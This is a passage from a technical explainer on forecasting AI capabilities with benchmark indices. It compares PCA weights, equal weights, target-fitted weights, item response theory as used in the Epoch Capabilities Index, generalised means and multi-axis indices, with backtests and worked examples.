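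Substituting the line into the S-curve gives another S-curve, with time in place of the index. A forecaster could therefore fit benchmark scores to dates directly and get a curve of the same shape, but going through the index helps because it uses more data. A new benchmark may have scores for only a few models released within months of each other, which is too little to show how fast scores rise. The index line can be fitted to years of older models, and fitting the S-curve only requires models that differ in ability.

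A forecast of what AI will be able to do should use a line through the best models at each date. If the best models are 0.8 ahead of the average in this example, a line through all the models gives dates that are a year too late. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes this approach with compute, estimating the upper boundary of performance among many different models and checking whether that boundary is stable over time.

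The slope of the line can also change. Epoch AI found that the top score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. One of those first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6. A forecaster who extended the older slope from that score would have expected about 140 by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147.

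*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) states that such a forecast assumes the line continues beyond the data and the conversion from index to target stays valid for much larger models. It cites a 2026 study in which Held predicted the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters to within 0.2%, by extrapolating to 300 times the compute of the largest training run in the data. Loss measures how well a model predicts text. This result supports long extrapolations of loss from compute, but it doesn't test the conversion to a benchmark score.

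### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues developed this approach in 2024 as a cheaper alternative to ordinary scaling laws, which require a developer to train similar models at several sizes. They used 77 existing models from 21 families, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, and called the results "observational scaling laws". Three relations connect compute, capability and performance:

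- Scores on standard benchmarks ≈ weighted sums of a few capabilities, *S*
- *S* ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν, where θ and ν differ between families
- Logit of the target score ≈ β × *S* + α, with the same β and α for every family

The capability measures come from PCA, with PC1 accounting for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three components for about 97%. Within each model family, PC1 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). Some families gained more capability than others from the same compute, so compute alone predicted scores less well across families.

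In the best-known test, Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on two collections of agentic tasks. These were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. They fitted the S-curve to the weaker models and accurately predicted the held-out scores, even though those scores were more than 10% higher than any in the fitting data.

GPT-4 already existed, and the prediction used its scores on simpler tests such as MMLU and HumanEval, so it did not forecast when a model that good would appear. The result supports the S-curve but doesn't test the line from dates to capability. It also isn't evidence for PC1 weights, because Ruan and colleagues used three components and fitted their combination to the target scores. For both agentic collections, the resulting combination gave a large weight to HumanEval, the coding test.

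Ruan and colleagues also tested their predictions on future models by publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checking them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas predicted the new models' scores well on tasks such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, which some researchers had thought models learn suddenly and unpredictably at a certain size. For the arithmetic tasks, they removed the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from the index because it may cover the same skill.

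### A backtest of six methods

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested the line and the S-curve together in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Their co-author Marius Hobbhahn also worked on the European proposal. The team compared six methods, which start from either release date or training compute and reach a benchmark score in one of three ways: directly, through PC1, or through Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a number calculated from the results of head-to-head contests, in this case people's choices between two models' answers.

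The data came from 38 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same benchmarks on openly available models. Pimpale and colleagues backtested each method with an expanding window. They fitted it to the models released before a cut-off date, predicted the scores of the models that came next, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the process. For each target benchmark, they recomputed PC1 without that benchmark and from past models only, so that the target scores would not help to predict themselves.

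| Method | Average error (scores run from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Release date → PC1 → benchmark | 0.082 |
| Release date → Elo → benchmark | 0.095 |
| Release date → benchmark | 0.125 |

The PC1 method had the lowest error of the six, about a third lower than the error from release date alone, which is good evidence that an index helps. The evidence that PC1 is better than Elo is weaker, because the gap is only 1.3 percentage points, few of the 38 models were at the frontier, and some test periods lasted only two months. PC1 also had an advantage in this test because it came from the same leaderboard as the targets, while Elo reflects which answers people prefer. The six methods did not include a plain average of the remaining benchmarks, so the test can't show whether PCA weights contributed anything.

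Pimpale and colleagues still used Elo for their real forecasts, largely because PC1 requires scores on the same benchmarks for every model, and the Open LLM Leaderboard didn't cover the leading closed models. Those models already had Elo ratings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the same limitation in observational scaling laws, which need a table of scores with few gaps. But they consider these laws better than their own gap-filling method for predicting how a model stronger than any in the table will perform.

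### What happened to the forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts for January 2026 eleven months in advance. They made separate forecasts for the best agents and for low-elicitation agents, whose developers had made little effort to improve the model's performance with tools and scaffolds. The forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) and RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where 0 is the starting code and 1 is a strong reference solution).

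Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions from an AI Digest survey of 421 people.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation, forecast | Best agents, forecast | Survey median | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | – | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

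The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. It was far too low on RE-Bench, where the best score at the end of 2024 was about 0.61. The forecast implied a gain of 0.12, and the actual gain was 0.52. The survey's forecasts were about as accurate on the first two benchmarks and much more accurate on RE-Bench.

The recorded outcomes aren't perfectly comparable. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have done better. The Cybench score comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had set up, according to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

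The low-elicitation forecasts are harder to check because few developers publish scores for a basic setup. *AI in 2025*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports 74% on SWE-bench for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. That is below the best score of 80.9%, so it may come from a simpler scaffold. If it does, the forecast of 54% was about 20 points too low.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out recent gains from letting models reason for longer. They fitted their line mostly to models from before those gains, which probably explains part of the error on Cybench and RE-Bench. But a line that rises too slowly would have made all three forecasts too low, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high, so at least one of the S-curves must also have been wrong.

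The SWE-bench Verified score may have fallen short of the 87% forecast partly because of the benchmark's ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions are faulty, and the many models it has run have together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to match their combined total to reach the forecast. RE-Bench scores, by contrast, can exceed 1, with a theoretical maximum of about 1.82, so an S-curve that levelled off at 1 would have ruled out the actual result.

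### Predicting a benchmark the index leaves out

Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven, which is a closer test of the step from index to target. Zhu split the 96 configurations into five groups and predicted each group's scores with a statistical model fitted to the other four, recomputing the factors each time so that the scores being predicted couldn't influence them.

| Predictors | Error (standard deviations) | Variance explained |
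|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 0.741 | 46% |
| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors, timing and size | 0.438 | 80% |

Release timing and size add nothing once the factors are included. The three factors clearly beat the average on three of the four benchmarks, but the difference on the fourth, τ²-Bench, could be due to chance. The advantage grew when Zhu used four or five factors. It was also slightly larger on the eight other benchmarks, so the information a single index loses isn't specific to economic tasks.

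These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its coefficients small. With the two methods based on decision trees, the plain average won on all four economic benchmarks, and by a wider margin than it lost under ridge regression. The ridge result is more believable, because the trees fitted the scores worse and had only 96 rows to learn from. But Zhu's analysis plan hadn't specified which method to use, and whether the plain average wins depends on that choice.

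The single index in this comparison is an equally weighted average, so Zhu didn't test PC1 weights. Zhu also tested one factor alone, which had an error of 0.950 and explained only 11% of the variance. This result doesn't show how well PC1 would predict, because the factor comes from the three-factor solution, which divides the shared ability among factors, whereas PC1 is designed to capture as much of it as possible. All the correlations in Zhu's table are high, so PC1 would weight the benchmarks almost equally and would probably predict about as well as the average.

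The five groups also mix old and new models, so a low error shows that scores on one benchmark can predict scores on another, but not that past models' scores can predict those of future models.

In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) compared PCA with a method designed for prediction. They wanted to predict a large model's benchmark scores before anyone trains it, given the smallest model in the same family. In the PCA version, which they adapted from Ruan and colleagues, compute predicts the components and the components predict the scores. Their own method, Sloth, also assumes a few underlying skills, but it estimates them together with their relation to a model's size and the amount of training data. It therefore finds the skills that best predict scores from those inputs, whereas PCA derives its components without using compute.

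The Sloth paper tested the methods on twelve benchmarks, leaving out one model family at a time. Sloth often had lower prediction errors than the alternatives, including the PCA version, which is a reason to choose weights by how well they predict when the goal is forecasting. However, the PCA version predicted from total compute alone, while Sloth used model size and the amount of training data separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Sloth also needs parameter counts and training data amounts, which the leading developers mostly keep secret.

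### How the weights move the date

The example with two coding tests, A and B, and a memory test, C, gives an idea of how much the weights matter to a forecast date, which the tests above show little about. Suppose A and B are each at 60 out of 100 and gain 10 points a year, while C is at 30 and gains 5. The three have equal spreads, so weights for standardised scores also apply to the raw scores. The forecaster wants to know when the index will reach 80.

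If C has weight *w* and the coding tests share the rest, the index starts at 60 − 30*w* and gains 10 − 5*w* a year. The time to reach 80 is therefore

Years = (20 + 30*w*) / (10 − 5*w*)

| Weights | C's weight | Index today | Gain per year | Years to reach 80 | C's score by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, with a near-copy of A added | 13% | 56.0 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 43 |
| PCA | 22% | 53.4 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 45 |
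| Equal | 33% | 50.0 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 48 |
| C alone | 100% | 30.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 80 |

Giving C a larger weight delays the forecast date because C both has further to go and improves more slowly. Adding a redundant coding test brings the date forward by about five months, even though nothing about AI has changed.

The PCA date is also uncertain because the weights are estimates. With ten models, one standard error in either direction puts C's weight between about 1% and 30%, and the date between 2.1 and 3.4 years away. This range leaves out uncertainty in the growth rates. If all three tests improved 20% more slowly, the PCA date would move from 3.0 to 3.7 years away, about as much as switching to equal weights moves it.

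Ceilings can matter even more. A and B reach 100 after four years and then stop. If the forecaster gives C 48% of the weight, which makes the index follow all three tests equally closely, the formula gives 4.5 years for the index to reach 80. But after year four only C can raise the index, so it reaches 80 after 5.7 years. Whenever the predicted date falls after some test has reached its ceiling, the forecaster should extrapolate the tests separately and then combine them.

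### What it means to cross a threshold

When the PCA index reaches 80, the coding tests are at 90 and the memory test is at 45. A reader who hears that "AI has reached 80" could easily assume that memory is near 80 too, but any set of scores whose weighted average is 80 gives the same index value.

If no test score can exceed 100 and the weights add to one, an index of 80 guarantees a score of at least 100 − 20/*w* on a test with weight *w*. With the PCA weights, that minimum is 49 for each coding test but only 9 for memory. With equal weights, it is 40 for each test. Adding the near-copy removes the guarantee for memory, since perfect coding scores and a memory score of zero would give an index of 87. A forecaster who needs memory to reach 50 should make that a separate condition.

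An index can stay close to its forecast while some abilities improve faster than expected. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence predicted that the Epoch Capabilities Index would continue to rise at its recent pace of 15.5 points a year, from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. Claude Fable 5's score of 162 in June was close to that path. Cotra had also predicted what AI would be able to do in five areas. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) judged mathematics to be well ahead of those predictions, games a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. The index could have followed the same path if different areas had been ahead.

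### What one unit of the index means

Index units are arbitrary, so a model that scores 160 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 80. The size of a PC1 unit depends on how spread out the models in the table are. On Epoch AI's index, one point is a twentieth of the distance between its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Multiplying the whole index by ten, or adding 100 to it, doesn't change a forecast, because the threshold changes in the same way. A nonlinear change of scale does affect the forecast. Suppose a benchmark score has risen from 20% to 50% to 80% in two equal periods. The rise is linear in both percentage points and logits. One more step of the same size gives an impossible 110% in percentage points, but 94% in logits. Someone who then observes 94% could report a slowdown in percentage points or steady progress in logits. Whether an index is accelerating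 also depends on its scale, so the forecaster should choose the scale before looking for a change in pace.

The index is easier to understand when converted to compute. Ruan and colleagues expressed a model's capability as the compute that a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match it. If the Llama 2 models follow the line index = log₁₀(compute) − 22, an index of 2 corresponds to 10²⁴ operations, and each further half-point corresponds to about three times as much compute. The conversion is less reliable for today's leading models, which are far stronger than any Llama 2 model, because it extends the Llama 2 line well past its last point.

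The other method converts the index back into a benchmark score. Cotra calculated that a score of 169 on Epoch AI's index corresponds to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. She expected the real score to be nearer 80%, because progress tends to slow as a test approaches saturation. This kind of prediction is easy to check, but it reintroduces the errors of the S-curve.

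### Running an honest backtest

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns points out that PCA isn't testable in the way that a factor analysis is. PCA makes no claim about how the scores arise, so no set of scores can contradict it. A forecaster can only test the predictions, and small lapses can make those look much better than they are. A sound procedure has these steps:

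1. Write down the target, the error measure and the methods to compare before seeing any results.
2. Pick a cut-off date and remove every model released after it. Also remove benchmarks created later and scores that nobody had published by then.
3. Remove the target benchmark from the score table, along with any near-copies of it.
4. Using only what remains, fill the gaps, standardise the scores and compute the weights.
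5. Fit the line and the S-curve to the same data, and predict the later models with a range for each prediction.
6. Move the cut-off forward and repeat.
7. Run simpler methods on exactly the same data, including release date alone, no change since the cut-off, and an equally weighted index.
8. Report the errors separately for each forecasting distance, such as three, six and twelve months.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because software can standardise the whole table at once. The averages and standard deviations then contain information about future models, as do any missing scores filled in from them. Ruan and colleagues avoided this by fitting every such step to the weaker models and then applying it to the stronger ones.

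A forecaster can learn whether PCA weights improve a forecast only by comparing the PCA-weighted index with an equally weighted one in the seventh step. Neither Pimpale and colleagues nor Zhu made that comparison, although it would take little extra work. The forecaster should also check the errors in predicted dates, because two sets of weights can give similar scores for next year but predict that a distant threshold will be crossed years apart.

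The eighth step matters because errors grow as forecasts extend further ahead. Pimpale and colleagues' Elo method had an average error of 9.5 points in backtests, some as short as two months. They then published a forecast for eleven months ahead, and its error on Cybench was 16 points. The backtests also had different targets from the forecast, so they were a poor guide to how wrong it might be. A forecaster with three years of data can test one-year forecasts a few times but can't properly test a five-year one. The repeated tests also share most of their data, so ten cut-off dates provide much less evidence than ten independent forecasts.

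Backtests can also look good because developers have started training for the test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites research by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that training on the tested tasks can make performance seem more predictable and mix in effects of the date. A backtest is more informative if it includes some targets that developers had no reason to train for.

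Even a careful backtest allows the forecaster to try many versions and keep the best one. Publishing the formula before the new models exist prevents this, and Ruan and colleagues did so in 2024. Zhu's safeguard was weaker. File records show that Zhu saved the analysis plan 59 minutes before capturing the leaderboard, but Zhu made it public only afterwards. The published record of an index forecast should include the weights, averages and standard deviations, the line, the S-curve and the date for checking the result.

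## Choosing between PCA weights and other weights

The methods a forecaster might backtest against each other differ in their assumptions, the data they require and how they tend to fail.

| Method | Assumption | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA weights | What the dimensions share is what matters | A nearly full table with many models | Neglects a capability that varies separately |
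| Equal weights | Every column matters equally | Only the scores themselves | Counts similar tests several times |
| Chosen weights | The person choosing knows what matters | A clear purpose | Builds in the chooser's mistakes |
| Weights fitted to a target | The past relation to the target will continue | Target scores for many models | Fits noise |
| Item response theory | One ability and each test's difficulty explain the scores | Overlapping scores, with gaps allowed | Hides specialisation |
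| Generalised mean | Strengths can't fully make up for weaknesses | Scores on comparable scales | One very hard test dominates |
| Several indices | A few abilities develop separately | Many scores, or strong assumptions | The abilities are hard to tell apart |

### Equal weights

Equal weights are hard to beat when the dimensions are positively correlated, because almost any positive weights then produce nearly the same index. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gives an example in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). One index counts X once and Y twice, and another counts X twice and Y once. The two indices have a correlation of 0.80 even if X and Y are uncorrelated, and 0.98 if X and Y have a correlation of 0.8.

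The same holds for larger tables. Suppose that *p* standardised dimensions all have the same correlation *r* with each other, and that an index uses weights *w* that add to one. Its correlation with the equally weighted index is

√[(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*p*) / (*r* + (1 − *r*)Σ*w*²)]

Take twelve dimensions and give six of them three times as much weight as the other six:

| Correlation between dimensions | Correlation with the equally weighted index |
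|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 |
| 0.79 (the average in Zhu's table) | 0.997 |

*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) calculates how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using equal weights instead of the ideal ones. The calculation assumes uncorrelated, standardised dimensions whose ideal coefficients are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and it replaces each coefficient with 0.5. The expected loss per dimension is the average squared gap between the ideal coefficient and 0.5, which is 1/48 of the target's variance, or about 6% in total for three dimensions. Wainer's published figure is half as large because the proof omits a factor of two, but the corrected loss is still modest.

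In practice nobody knows the ideal weights, and estimating them adds error. Regression, which chooses the weights that best predict a target in the available data, partly fits noise in that data, and a few unusual cases can pull the weights a long way. Equal weights avoid both problems. Dawes compares the methods by how strongly their predictions correlate with the outcome:

| Prediction | Cases | Predictors | Random positive weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
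|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' first-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 111 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression clearly outperformed equal weights only with 861 cases. Dawes concludes that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal weights on new data. The European table and Zhu's each have about eight models per benchmark, and many of those models are closely related.

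Dawes's comparisons concern regression, so they don't settle whether PC1 weights forecast better than equal ones. No published study seems to have tested that directly for AI scores. The two would probably tie on many current tables. In the European example, PCA weights and equal weights produce indices that correlate above 0.999, so a backtest would show almost no difference between them.

Two highly correlated indices can still give different forecasts. In the earlier example with two coding tests and a memory test, the PCA index and the equally weighted index have a correlation of 0.99, yet they reach 80 after 3.0 and 3.6 years respectively. The correlation depends on how existing models differ from each other, while the forecast date also depends on how fast each capability is improving.

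Real indices show a milder version of this. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* compares its own capability measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different set of benchmarks. The two have a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The best score grew by 1.24 standard deviations a year on the paper's measure and 1.16 on the Epoch index. At those rates, a rise of three standard deviations would take 2.4 years on the paper's measure and 2.6 years on the Epoch index.

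The choice of weights can also matter more for other statistics than for an average. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) studies how well models reproduce the values of people in different countries. It compares weighting 11 value dimensions equally with weighting 160 questions equally. The two methods' rankings of models had a correlation of 0.93 for average accuracy, but only 0.57 for how evenly accuracy was spread across countries.

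### Weights chosen by people

A forecaster who knows what the index is for can set the weights directly. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weighted set of capabilities.

The forecasting platform Metaculus applies the same idea in its indices, which combine forecasts on several questions into a number between −100 and 100. An index's author decides how much each question counts and whether a "yes" raises or lowers the total. For an index of how ready the world will be for artificial general intelligence, workshop participants each had ten points to distribute, and eight questions emerged as the most important.

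The participants also debated how correlated the questions were, because they wanted questions that complemented each other, whereas PCA gives more weight to questions that overlap. A group's average can hide sharp disagreement about what matters. A forecaster using a panel should therefore calculate a date from each member's weights as well as from the average, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on whose weights it uses.

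Another option is to borrow weights from research on people. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving each dimension of the AGI Score 10% and proposes weights based on how strongly each human ability tracks general intelligence. The formula is

Weight = λ × human loading + (1 − λ) × structural importance

The human loadings come from factor analysis of people's test results, and structural importance is a judgement about which abilities the others depend on. Each set sums to one across the ten dimensions. Reynolds would vary λ from 0.6 to 0.9 and publish the resulting range of scores beside the equally weighted score.

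Reynolds's example gives 14% of the weight to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to visual and auditory processing, 7% each to memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6% to speed. With these weights, GPT-4's score rises from 27% to 30% and GPT-5's from 57% to 64%. The introduction's crude straight-line extrapolation would then reach 95% in late 2027 instead of the second half of 2028.

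Reynolds argues that equal weights are too lenient on systems that can't retain anything new, but the example weights are even more lenient. They cut the weight on memory storage from 10% to 7%, so a model with no such memory could score at most 93% instead of 90%.

The human loadings also share a weakness with PCA weights, because both give more weight to dimensions that correlate with the rest. Psychologists have tested far more people than there are AI systems, so using people's scores solves the shortage of models, but it assumes that abilities relate to each other in AI as they do in people. Reynolds treats the weights as a starting point and suggests revising them through experiments that weaken or improve one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the others.

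### Weights fitted to a target

If the forecast concerns something measurable, such as the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete, the forecaster can choose the weights that best predict it. PCA maximises variance and ignores the target, but two other methods use it in different ways:

- **Regression** finds the weighted sum that has the highest correlation with the target.
- **Partial least squares** finds the weighted sum that has the highest covariance with the target, with squared weights adding to one. Covariance grows with both the correlation and the spread of the weighted sum, so the method is a compromise between regression and PCA.

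For standardised scores, the first set of weights from partial least squares is proportional to each dimension's correlation with the target. Suppose that in the example with coding tests A and B and memory test C, the target has correlations of 0.5 with A and B and 0.6 with C. The methods then give these weights:

| Method | A | B | C | Variance in the target explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 39% | 39% | 22% | 37% |
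| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 43% |
| Partial least squares | 31% | 31% | 38% | 44% |
| Regression | 22% | 22% | 57% | 48% |

PCA does worst here because it gives the least weight to the most useful predictor. But it would beat equal weights if the target correlated at 0.6 with A and B and only 0.2 with C.

The regression figure holds only if the forecaster knows the true correlations. With 30 models, regression can hardly separate the effects of A and B because their scores are so similar. The true coefficients are 0.19 each, but a typical error would change them to about 0.48 and −0.11, so an improvement on B would lower the forecast. Partial least squares is steadier because it uses each dimension's correlation with the target separately. Ridge regression, which Zhu used to predict economic benchmarks, also limits the problem.

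*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tests another kind of target-based weight on 21 model configurations. It estimates accuracy on HMMT, a student mathematics competition, by combining one saved answer per question with scores on two similar competitions and two less related tests. A test gets more weight if its description resembles HMMT's, and less if it also resembles several other tests in the set. Estimates made with these weights had lower error than those made with equal weights, but varied more. On a different mathematics test, adding scores from related tests increased the estimated error.

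Target-fitted weights are most useful when many models already have target scores. They are hardest to fit for the forecasts people often care about most, such as when AI will do a job that no current system can do.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index handles gaps

The Epoch Capabilities Index replaces a fixed list of weights with a curve for each benchmark. The approach comes from item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, lets examiners compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the basic formula:

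Score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The method estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together:

1. Start every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
2. Use the formula to predict each score in the table, skipping the empty cells.
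3. Adjust all the numbers to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.
4. Fix the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

This lets us compare models that have taken different tests. For example, suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
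|---|---|---|---|
| J | 88% | – | 2.0 |
| K | 98% | 27% | 3.9 |
| L | – | 50% | 4.9 |

The easy test gives an ability of 2.0 for J and 3.9 for K. K scored 27% on the hard test, which puts that test's difficulty 1.0 unit above K's ability, at 4.9. L scored 50% on the hard test, so L's ability is also 4.9. The method can therefore place L well above J even though they have no test in common. To use PCA, the forecaster would have to drop J and L or fill in their missing scores.

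The accuracy of this method depends on the links between tests. If K had scored 99% on the easy test, its estimated ability would rise by 0.7, and so would L's. Such errors matter less when there is more overlap, so Epoch AI requires each model to have results on at least four benchmarks. The dataset in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs have no score.

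The curve also accounts for saturation. At a slope of 1, adding 0.5 to a model's ability raises a predicted score of 50% by 12 points but a predicted score of 98% by less than one. So when several tests disagree about a model, those where it scores near 50% have the most influence on its estimated ability. A saturated test can still help estimate the abilities of weak models, whereas PCA gives it the same weight for every model.

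The resulting index predicts some outside measures well. Its R² with the logarithm of METR's time horizon is 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond scores alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, which helps forecasters describe a trend more concretely.

Item response theory doesn't remove the need to choose benchmarks carefully. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence, so near-copies cause double counting here too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* refitted the index 100 times on random subsets of benchmarks. In 95% of these runs, the best models improved by 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, so a gain of one unit could take from 1.6 to 2.3 years. The method also tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks, because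 nearly all models score close to zero on them.

Giving each model a single ability is a further simplification. The formula predicted scores that were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high for several Claude models on GeoBench, a test with images. Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks correlate with the index at between 0.46 and 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Squaring the lowest and highest correlations gives rough effective weights of 21% and 92%, so the index is much more closely related to some benchmarks than to others.

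Forecasters should also be careful about reading a bend in the index as a change in the pace of AI progress. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling in pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had moved the index to a Bayesian statistical model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets users compare AI models directly.

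### Rules that limit trade-offs

All the methods so far let a strength make up for a weakness. A generalised mean lets the forecaster decide how far that should go. For *n* scores *s*, it is

M = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The formula becomes the plain average at *p* = 1, the geometric mean at *p* = 0, and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. Lower values of *p* penalise weak scores more, and as *p* approaches −∞, the result approaches the lowest score.

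*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes averaging the generalized mean of the AGI Score's ten dimensions over all exponents *p* from −1 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The 58% is one point above the plain average of the ten scores in the introduction's table. GPT-5's other figures are low mainly because it scores 0% on long-term memory storage. Raising that score to 30% would lift the plain average only from 57% to 60%, but it would lift the geometric mean from about 15% to 54%.

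These results depend on the floor used for zero scores. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39%. Test scores can't distinguish an ability of one millionth from an ability of 1%, so the size of the floor needs a separate justification.

Fourati supports the combined measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which the Pro version scored about 18%. This is weak evidence because percentages on different scales have no fixed relation to each other.

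The rule becomes riskier with ordinary benchmarks, whose difficulty depends on what their makers wanted to test. On the 17 benchmarks Fourati takes from Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 has a plain average of 58% but a harmonic mean of 11%. Removing one extremely hard mathematics contest, on which GPT-5.1 scored 1%, would raise the harmonic mean to 28%. A low score on that contest doesn't make a model useless for most work. Before applying the rule, a forecaster should therefore rescale each dimension so that a low value means the model performs too poorly for the forecaster's purpose.

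Taking the lowest score is the strictest rule and the easiest to explain. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero on the AGI Score because both score zero on memory storage, leaving no trend to extrapolate. The forecaster would have to predict progress on memory storage directly, using evidence about research on it.

### Several indices instead of one

Separate indices avoid the question of how much weight to give each capability. The simplest version keeps a general index and adds one for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a method that keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates each model's ability from benchmarks in one field. The results are useful for comparing models' profiles, but Epoch AI warns against using them to assess long-term trends in a field.

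Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses these indices to show that Claude models have mostly scored higher in software and lower in mathematics than their general scores. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

A four-axis index from September 2026 goes further by scoring every model on four abilities and letting each benchmark depend on them to different degrees. It also includes human groups, from average people to committees of experts, and extends the recent trend in the best models to estimate when AI will pass each group.

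| Axis | Typical tests | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average people | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, chemistry, biology | Probably above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
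| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Not tested | None |

The separate dates are more informative than one date for all four, but they rest on very little data. Only 6% of the cells in the table contain scores. Repeated runs of the statistical model initially found different sets of axes, so it needed two additional assumptions. One requires experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. The other treats each new release in a model family as likely, but not certain, to improve on the last.

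With both assumptions, ten runs agreed on the axes, but four of them placed the human groups differently. In those four, AI was about to pass every human group on agentic tasks but was still behind average people on fluid intelligence. The human figures for agentic tasks come from only a few measurements. The index predicts left-out scores much better than a one-ability version, which is good evidence for separate abilities, but nobody has yet backtested its dates.

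ADeLe, a test framework with 18 dimensions, starts from what the questions demand instead of the correlations between scores. An AI judge rated how much each of 16,108 questions demands on each dimension, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a scientific field. A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the difficulty level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more on any other dimension than on that one. Adding new models to the comparison doesn't change the old models' scores.

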